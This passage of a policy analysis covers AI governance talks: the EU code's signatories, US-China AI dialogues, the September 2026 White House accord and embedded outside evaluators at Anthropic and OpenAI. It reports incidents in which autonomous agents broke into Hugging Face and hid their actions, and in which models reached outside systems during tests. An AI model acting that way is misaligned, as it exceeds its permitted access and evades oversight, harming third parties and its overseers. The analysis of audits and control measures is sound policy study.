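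People outside the companies could also judge what was practical. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, independently reviewed the second draft. He concluded in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could mostly meet even the most intensive requirements, though he had other criticisms. With more such reviews, the chairs could have relied less on what companies said about their own costs.

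### Who signed

Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models* reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI were still studying the text the day after publication. The Commission set no deadline for signing but asked existing model makers to sign before 1 August, according to its *General FAQ*. Most large Western developers agreed to sign.

The Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Mistral signed even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Many of the other signatories, such as Fastweb and LINAGORA, do not build frontier models, so the safety chapter requires little of them.

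Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act. Meta had raised much the same objections to the second draft, so the later concessions did not change its position. They may have helped persuade Google and Microsoft, which had asked for some of them, to sign, but neither company has published enough about its decision to be sure. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek also did not sign.

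Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. The company said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the code harmful to innovation, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI must therefore show in some other way that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. Because companies could sign chapters separately, the Commission got xAI's safety commitments despite the disagreement over copyright. If xAI had been required to accept the whole code, it might not have signed at all.

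### What has happened since August 2026

For its first year, the code carried no threat of penalties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

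There is little public evidence yet of how signatories have behaved under these powers. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to agree on how to apply the code consistently. The Commission's page for September 2026 reported the taskforce and the signatures, but no findings on whether any company had kept its commitments.

In the first draft of the code, companies would have published their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, with sensitive passages removed. Under the final code, they send these documents to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. After the Seoul summit, anyone could see which companies had published a framework. Under the code, the AI Office sees much more than the public does, so the public has to rely on it to notice when a company falls short.

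Under the *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories will often have to use at least the best methods available, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. That standard should rise as testing improves, without anyone renegotiating the text. But the AI Office and the companies have to agree on which methods are the best, which leaves much room for dispute.

Because Meta did not sign the code, the AI Office has to judge its compliance without the shared template that signatories use. If the office accepts weaker evidence from Meta than it expects from signatories, other companies will have a reason to leave the code or refuse to sign the next version.

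## The talks between the United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials have published no drafts from their talks on AI, whereas the experts who wrote the European code published three. Outsiders have to rely mostly on each government's own summaries, officials' speeches and leaks to journalists. Between November 2023 and November 2026, the two countries' presidents reached some agreement on AI at five meetings, but their officials have held only two confirmed sessions on the subject.

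### One session in Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after both governments had signed the Bletchley declaration. Fudan University researchers trace the official talks to that meeting, where the presidents agreed that their governments should discuss AI. Officials took 181 days to arrange the first session, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024.

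Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both technology specialists, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the science, industry and planning ministries and the internet regulator.

Neither delegation seems to have had a mandate to change policy. American officials told reporters beforehand that they would not negotiate their limits on technology exports, the topic China most wanted to discuss. In Geneva, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

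The first round of AI talks between the United States and China produced no joint statement and no agreed project, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive". That August, the two governments discussed holding a second round at a suitable time but never set a date.

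### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi met again in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting.

The commitment to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons required almost nothing of either government. The United States had already adopted this policy in its 2022 nuclear review. China's leaders keep tight personal control of their arsenal and had no apparent wish to share that control with an AI system. Neither country would lose sales, chips or a research lead by agreeing.

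The commitment to keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control didn't require the United States and China to define a dangerous model or appoint staff. Neither side could check the other's compliance, because foreign inspectors can't look inside either country's nuclear command system. Fearon's theory predicts little haggling over such a commitment. The commitment also leaves many risks uncovered. For example, it would still be met if an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president had ten minutes to respond, because a human would make the decision.

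The presidents of the United States and China took a year to agree on even a one-sentence commitment to keep AI out of the control of nuclear warheads. Before their 2023 meeting, the South China Morning Post reported that they would make this pledge, but they announced none. In May 2024 an American arms control official publicly urged China to make the commitment, and Xi did so six months later.

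Agreeing on a working agenda is much harder. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese state-media account of the 2026 talks, lists some of the questions the governments would have to settle: what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report and how quickly, what information to share, and what happens if one side stays silent.

A government that reports a runaway AI system reveals a weakness in one of its own companies, perhaps to the rival best placed to exploit it. If the United States and China agree on which models are dangerous, one may later use that definition to justify withholding such models, or the chips that train them, from the other.

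### A restart inside the trade talks

Biden left office in January 2025, and the official talks stayed frozen until President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted a foreign ministry spokesman saying the two presidents had agreed to talks between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

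The officials then disagreed about scope and timing. These disputes delayed the negotiations until the governments included the first session in their trade talks in New York, according to the Korean journalist 최's *미중, 선전 APEC계기 AI 협력 틀 구축 논의, 기술패권 경쟁 속 실무협의*, which cites the South China Morning Post. China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent had led the session, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*.

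Bessent and He Lifeng far outranked the officials who went to Geneva, and both could take a proposal straight to their presidents. But they were also responsible for tariffs, farm purchases and investment, and neither is an AI specialist. Someone involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian that time had been very short, so the two countries left specific questions for November.

### Two names for one dialogue

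Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government published its own list of results. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the relevant passages.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits of SI | Exchange views on risks and benefits of AI |
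| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence" instead. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported, and kept using its own.

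The White House uses "SI" for AI as a whole, so the two texts cover the same ground. The disagreement might have mattered if the Americans had used the phrase in its usual sense, AI far more capable than any human, because there would be no incidents involving such systems to report yet. Publishing separate texts let both governments avoid an argument about the name, but it left them with no agreed wording to consult if they later disagree about what they promised.

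The need for a channel was clear by then. Earlier in 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide what they had done, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. If an American company's agents similarly broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

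### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release. He also said Trump and Xi's next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

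The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence about AI, in which Xi says the countries should communicate more about its safety risks and ensure that it always stays under human control.

Bessent went further on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons. But Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention military systems. Bessent also did not explain how much involvement he meant, which could range from a commander approving a whole operation once to confirming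 every strike.

The officials' own session is harder to trace. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese outlet UDN, reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave only the month. Abiri proposed that the talks next address what developers must do before they release a system.

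It remains unclear whether officials met on 27 November or, if they did, what they produced. Either government could claim that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was the promised exchange, since neither had specified who would take part.

### The link to chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It tightened the rules a month before Biden and Xi met in 2023 and again about two weeks after they met in Lima. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules against renting certain advanced chips remotely, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

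A China Daily editorial published the week before, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), had said that Washington was contradicting itself by promoting AI cooperation while limiting high-tech exports. A Chinese commentator quoted by Asia Times argued that the Americans would not compromise on anything China truly cared about.

On 20 November, Trump said the United States and China could build safeguards together. He signalled that the chip restrictions would stay, though older chips might be sold, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

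China wants to discuss access to chips, a competitive issue, alongside safety. So far the United States has refused to trade one for the other. Older chips may not be much of an incentive anyway. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200, the best chip they can buy under licence. Newer chips might tempt them more, but Washington most wants to withhold those.

The dispute has not stopped the leaders from meeting or agreeing on general statements. It probably does more harm to the detailed work, which would require officials to show each other how they test models and admit when their safeguards fail. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts without trading concessions. That will be difficult while the two men in charge spend most of their time together trading concessions on tariffs.

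Both sides may also think they can wait. Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If both are right, each government expects to bargain from a stronger position later, as Dulles did in 1955.

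### What the leaders started and what stopped

| Leaders' meeting | Agreement on AI | What officials did next |
|---|---|---|
| California, November 2023 | Hold government talks | Met once, after 181 days |
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the use of nuclear weapons | Held no further session |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Hold government talks | Met after about four months, during trade talks |
| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and an incident channel | Planned a November session; outcome unclear |
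| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human control of AI; military decisions too, in the American account | Unclear |

The talks depended on the two countries' leaders. Officials met in Geneva because Biden and Xi had told them to, and the freeze ended only when Trump and Xi decided to end it. Only a president could credibly make the nuclear statement, since in the United States the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons.

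In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI, an agreement very close to the one Biden and Xi had made in 2023. A leader's approval evidently does not last long unless someone else sets dates and assigns tasks.

The United States and China held no second session in the eight months between the Geneva talks and the end of Biden's term. Staff turnover can't explain that delay, because the American officials involved were still in office. Disagreement over the agenda probably explains more of it. The governments had announced no permanent team to continue the talks, and those officials left with Biden in January 2025. But the new administration was hostile to global AI rules and might not have continued the talks even with a full team in place.

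Other talks between the two governments offer a rough comparison. One military working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communication, and another met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). An agriculture group under the countries' new trade board held its first meeting on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry reported the meeting the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*.

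Each of these groups had a defined subject and officials who already worked on it, which makes meetings easier to arrange but doesn't guarantee a result. The agriculture group announced no commitments. Differing views within the American administration had slowed the two militaries' work on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which was still unfinished. Disagreement at home, Putnam's second table, can hold up a deal even when officials from the two countries meet regularly.

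It isn't obvious which officials the two governments should assign to talks on AI. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single institution that can test models, has authority over national security, and can coordinate diplomacy. A treasury secretary can't judge whether a strange result in a model test warrants an alert to Beijing, and an engineer who can may not have the authority to send one.

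Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that each country would first need to make its AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other and probably assign technical staff to the job. None of this requires another summit, though Trump and Xi could order the work when they meet at the G20 in Miami in December 2026.

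### Unofficial dialogues

American and Chinese experts have kept talking when their governments have not. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have run a joint dialogue on AI since October 2019, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Participants in such meetings, which diplomats call Track 2, can't commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss awkward subjects but can't settle them.

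It is hard to tell how much the Tsinghua and Brookings experts influenced the official talks. They had been discussing AI and international security for five years before the Lima statement, and may have made its idea more familiar in Beijing. But the American government did not need them to suggest the policy, because it had already adopted it and was openly asking for it.

It is also hard to tell whether a separate series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists influenced the official talks. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that included AI copying itself without human approval and AI helping people build weapons of mass destruction. In September 2026, Bessent named uncontrollable agents and the spread of biological and cyber weapons as possible subjects for the official dialogue, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway'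 for global governance*. He may have taken these subjects from the scientists' work, but the Hugging Face attack would have led him to include uncontrollable agents anyway.

Experts may get a more direct role. According to 최, the two governments have considered a permanent body for AI cooperation that would include researchers and companies as well as officials. The body could give officials some of the technical knowledge they lack, and its members might stay on when an administration changes.

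## The White House accord of September 2026

On 24 September 2026, President Donald Trump gave a state dinner for Xi Jinping in Washington. According to several news reports, the idea for an agreement among American AI companies came up during the meal. Five days later, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is about 300 words long. The companies took another 65 days to attach the first dates to it.

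### From the dinner to the signing

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. NDTV reports that they discussed worries about AI regulation. Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, about principles that the main AI companies could agree on before they next met Trump. Zuckerberg sent other executives a draft, and Huang helped persuade them.

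24h's *Dấu ấn Mark Zuckerberg trong thỏa thuận AI của Nhà Trắng*, a Vietnamese article based on Politico and Business Insider reports, adds that Zuckerberg, Johnson and Huang stayed in constant contact to finish the text. Huang sought support from the heads of Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI, and from OpenAI's president. He was a useful ally because Trump used to call him at night to consult him on major policy decisions, according to Hindustan Times' *How Donald Trump and Jensen Huang forged their powerful alliance*.

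Most of this story comes from unnamed sources. Gold relied on one source for her Semafor article, and two others confirmed it. Politico's reporters cited five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said Huang and administration officials had helped shape the draft, according to Stan's *‘This is a start’* (2026). Some people may have spoken to both outlets, so the accounts rest on five to eight sources. Meta declined to comment to Politico. Zuckerberg has described the accord publicly, but in the remarks reporters quoted, he did not claim to have written it.

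The timetable was tight. Late on 28 September, the White House still had not confirmed the next day's lunch, although CNN had named some of the guests (Deccan Chronicle's *AI Bosses Head to White House as Safety Pressure Builds* (2026)).

About two dozen chief executives came to the lunch, where Zuckerberg presented the text. Trump and Johnson persuaded the AI companies to agree to it. After the executives agreed, a smaller group moved to the Roosevelt Room to settle the principles with White House aides and advisers, according to 凤凰网's *黄仁勋等科技领袖私下游说Anthropic CEO 质疑AI警告过于极端* (2026), a Chinese account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

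### The dispute with Amodei

In the Roosevelt Room, Huang and others asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, why he spoke in such extreme terms about AI's abilities and dangers. Amodei replied that companies had to tell the public the truth about their models and not play down the risks. He had also raised safety concerns during the lunch, and Zuckerberg had answered that the best way to address them was for the whole industry to implement the principles.

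These details also come from unnamed people, and the articles that retell the Journal's report differ in tone. 凤凰网 describes executives questioning Amodei and does not include Zuckerberg among them. Infobae's *Los líderes tecnológicos confrontan al CEO de Anthropic por sus advertencias* (2026) calls the exchange a confrontation. Dagens PS's *Techmiljardärerna rök ihop om AI bakom Vita husets stängda dörrar* describes a bitter quarrel, with Huang and Zuckerberg leading the attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on the record that the meeting was one of the most constructive and collegial industry meetings he had seen. He may have made it sound friendlier than it was, but people can also disagree sharply about one subject and cooperate on another.

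In these accounts, the executives argued about what Amodei says in public and about the underlying question of whether AI development should slow down, as Amodei wanted. None of the accounts describes an argument over a clause of the accord. Trump had called fears about AI the "latest hoax" on 14 September, and hours before the signing he promised never to "stifle" the technology's growth, according to WHDH's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The signatories left the pace of development out of the accord, which is probably why Huang and Amodei could both sign it on the day they argued about that pace.

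### What the companies promised

The signatories begin by declaring that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. They then list four layers of controls and audits.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the signatories left open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems | What result would make the company hold a model back |
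| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether the team can delay a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work as intended | Who qualifies, what the outsider may see, and who sees the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the work and receive the reports | How often the directors meet and what makes them independent |

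The audit is weaker than it sounds, because the outside auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer builds a control meant to catch 60% of a model's attempts to break into outside computers. If it catches 60%, the auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended, even though it misses the other 40%.

Financial auditors largely avoid this problem because someone other than the company writes the accounting rules. The accord has no equivalent rules yet, and Business Standard points out that it provides for neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. The companies agreed instead to meet regularly and "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

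News outlets disagreed about how firmly the companies had committed. Republic World wrote that they "must" adopt the four layers, while Hindustan Times wrote that they "are expected to". The accord's strongest wording comes near the end, where the signatories state that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". They set no penalties or dates. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said he would appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people.

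The companies also acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as leaving open the possibility of tougher federal rules. But "these steps" were the companies' own four layers, so if Congress took up the suggestion, it would start from a draft that the regulated companies had written.

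The accord also doesn't make clear which models it covers. Its promises apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models", which could mean only a developer's most capable model or everything it has released in the past year. The definition matters a great deal for Nvidia, which mainly sells the chips that other signatories use. On the day of the signing, Trump gave officials 60 days to propose a definition of "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI, but that may not settle what a frontier model is.

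### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for OpenAI. Sam Altman, its chief executive, gave the keynote at the company's developer conference that day.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella all* also lists the heads of Broadcom and Palo Alto Networks among the guests. They may not all have been asked to sign, so their missing signatures are not evidence that they objected.

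The absence of Microsoft and Amazon still limits the accord. Both companies had signed the White House commitments of 2023, the Seoul commitments and the European code. They also sell access to other developers' models through their cloud businesses, and they have made no promise under the accord about how they check their own models.

### When one of the parties writes the draft

One of the companies making commitments in the 2026 accord drafted the text. Government officials controlled the draft of the 2023 White House commitments, and independent experts wrote the European code.

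This probably saved time, because a company that writes its own duties already knows it can accept them and has a fair idea of what rivals with similar businesses can accept. Zuckerberg also knew what the government wanted. According to 凤凰网, he spoke often with Trump and with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department oversees a government unit that tests AI. A draft by Amodei might have needed many more changes before Trump would sign it.

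But Zuckerberg thought each laboratory should set its own pace instead of coordinating with the others, and in an August call with Trump he had opposed an independent standards body for the industry, as 24h reports. The accord's opening line about each company's responsibility for its own technology fits his position. The signatories also let each company choose its auditor and design its controls.

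Underdal's law helps explain both the speed and the content of the accord. If the least willing party sets the level of an agreement anyway, the others can save weeks by letting that party write the first draft, but they lose the chance to use those weeks to persuade it to accept more.

Zuckerberg's influence is easy to overstate, though. Trump also signed the accord, and he had rejected limits on AI for weeks, so no drafter could have obtained a slowdown. A different drafter might have obtained smaller commitments, such as a duty to publish the auditor's findings.

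In Washington, Zuckerberg also proposed outside assessment, a duty he could have left out. Meta had refused to sign the European code, under which companies often need outside evaluation of their most capable models. His version gives Meta more freedom than the code does and involves no regulator. He may have preferred his own mild audit to a stricter one that Congress might design later.

### The dates that followed in December

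On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met representatives of the six signatories. The White House listed SpaceX among the six instead of xAI; Musk runs both. The accord's timetable, counted from the state dinner, is now as follows.

| Day | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 September 2026 | Zuckerberg and Johnson talk at the dinner |
| 5 | 29 September | Six companies sign |
| 70 | 3 December | The companies and the task force agree on dates |
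| 98 | 31 December | Deadline to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 129 | 31 January 2027 | Deadline for minimum standards; the companies also aim to have a board committee meet by then |

Semafor wrote that the meeting "adds heft" to the accord, as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Like the Seoul deadline, the new dates make it easier to catch a company that does nothing. On 1 January, for example, a reporter can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor.

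The technical controls still have no completion date, however. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes more of the White House statement than most reports do. By 31 December, the companies will announce only "a roadmap and timeline" for the controls that keep models out of other people's systems. A company could therefore meet that deadline with a plan to finish the controls in 2029.

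The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards, so the first auditors may sign contracts without knowing what they will check against. The statement calls these "minimum internal standards", which could mean one set for all six companies or six separate sets. If each company writes its own, the problem with checking that controls work "as intended" remains.

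Twenty-eight days is also a short time to hire an auditor. The company and the auditor have to agree on which models the auditor may examine, how much of the training process to reveal, and what happens to the findings. During the European talks, model makers complained that there were too few qualified outside evaluators. If that is still true, six large companies will be competing for the same few auditors in the same four weeks. Some may have begun their search in September. The others will be tempted to sign a vague contract and leave the details for 2027.

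### Did signing first save time?

By one comparison, the 2026 negotiations moved faster than those in 2023. The White House and seven companies took 78 days in 2023 to agree on a text without deadlines, while the 2026 signatories had a text and several deadlines after 70 days. But the later group had an easier task, since companies had spent three years making similar promises and already had staff who worked on them.

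The strongest evidence that the accord only postponed the hard bargaining comes from Amodei, who told reporters on the day he signed that the way to address AI's risks was "still under discussion". At the December meeting, officials and companies agreed on when an auditor should start, but apparently not on what the auditor may see or what happens after a bad report. They have put off some of the most difficult questions twice, first from September to December and then to the new year.

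Putting off those questions can still be sensible. Before 29 September, a company that disliked outside audits could say so and carry on as before. By December, refusing to discuss a date for them would have meant openly backing out of a promise its leader had signed beside the president. The signatories could therefore discuss when to hire auditors without first arguing over whether to have them.

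Signing first also weakened the bargaining position of the more safety-minded companies. In late September, a series of incidents in which AI agents had hacked outside systems alarmed people, and Trump wanted to show that the industry could police itself. Amodei was the industry's best-known advocate of caution, so his refusal to sign would have been embarrassing then. Two months later he had already signed, and a threat to withdraw over the wording of an audit contract would have carried less weight. It isn't known whether he tried to use his bargaining power before signing.

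Both effects are hard to measure because the six companies never tried to negotiate the details first. They might have spent a year defining an independent auditor, or the same lunch might have forced them to agree on a definition in a week.

### A start, or what they already did?

Zuckerberg defended the accord to reporters outside the White House as a first step on which every company could agree, and said more could follow, according to Stan. Amodei also stressed that it was only a start, although he and Zuckerberg want different things to come next. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the work as finished, according to Basu. The December meeting supports Zuckerberg's defence, because the parties returned to the text and added to it. The 2023 commitments never received deadlines of this kind.

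The main criticism is that the companies promised what they were already doing. Business Standard notes that developers already run their own evaluations, pay people to attack their models and publish safety assessments. All six signatories had published safety frameworks by March 2025. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had also signed the safety chapter of the European code, which committed them to outside evaluation in many cases. For these four, the accord's text adds little beyond the board committee, and some of them may already have had a similar one.

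The criticism is less convincing for the internal controls. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safeguards, but these failed when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude models reached outside systems during tests. Keeping a promise to prevent such hacking therefore requires companies to do more than they did before. Outsiders also have a good chance of noticing if a company breaks the promise, because the victims can complain.

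The board committee could also matter more than its place at the bottom of the list suggests. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, some OpenAI employees saw the danger but could not get the executives to act. Under the accord, the internal team reports to independent directors, who can overrule the executives. But the directors' first meeting is the only step in the December timetable that the companies merely "aim" to complete on time.

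## The frontier developers' talks on standards, evaluators and pace

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on frontier developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, agree on common safety standards, and limit how fast their models improve (Amodei, 2026). Together, these proposals went well beyond the White House accord he signed seventeen days later. Mostly the same companies discussed all three ideas. By December, evaluators were working inside Anthropic, the standards body was still a plan, and the developers had announced no joint limit on pace.

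### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei immediately committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", which Huamani and Chan describe as offices, badges and company laptops. The team would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

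Testing only finished models can miss some dangers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test that included an unreleased model. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), tests shortly before a release could not have caught the problem. Apollo does external testing itself, so it has an interest in the argument, but the timing of the attack supports it.

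Each company can make this promise alone because most of the promise's value doesn't depend on what rivals do. If OpenAI had refused, Anthropic's evaluators could still have found problems at Anthropic. The promise takes some staff time and carries some risk of leaks, but it doesn't require the company to delay a model. No one else had to approve the text, so no one could delay the promise by holding out for better terms.

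Work began quickly. Anthropic announced on 15 October, 33 days after the essay, that a team from METR had started to receive access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, which probably made the arrangements faster. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November, 65 days after the essay, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

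The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Apollo's terms at OpenAI. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays METR's terms from TechCrunch, and Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Laptops, office space, and tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
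| What the company may ask to remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| What employees say | Anthropic encourages them to talk as they would to colleagues | Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Both evaluators can tell readers when a company has removed something. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may still have to publish a conclusion without the evidence for it, which makes the conclusion easier for OpenAI to dispute.

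Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose good evaluators but fell short of Altman's pledge. The company presented the agreements as keeping its promises under the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September. METR's first assessment covers a single training run, OpenAI's largest of its type so far. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it may widen the access later.

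It is hard to say whether OpenAI has broken its promise, because the two companies never agreed on what "employee-like" means. They would have had to define the term in a joint text, but they might then still be negotiating the definition. Amodei seems to have expected the problem, since he also called on governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic.

Companies and evaluators still have to bargain over contracts, and they are very unequal. Most evaluators are small non-profits. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva, Brown University computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for their work. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess. But an evaluator that relies on a company for access still has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

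In the weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements, it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, but whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less.

The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents. METR has now agreed to work at both companies. If Apollo's four months at OpenAI began with the contract, they will end in about March 2027, so it is too early to know whether these teams find things the companies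 would have missed.

### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled executive order

A single company can admit an evaluator but can't set a common standard. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google's AI work, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful systems before their public release. Industry would provide most of the funding, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He modelled the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for American brokers. Hassabis stopped running Google's AI work in August and said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

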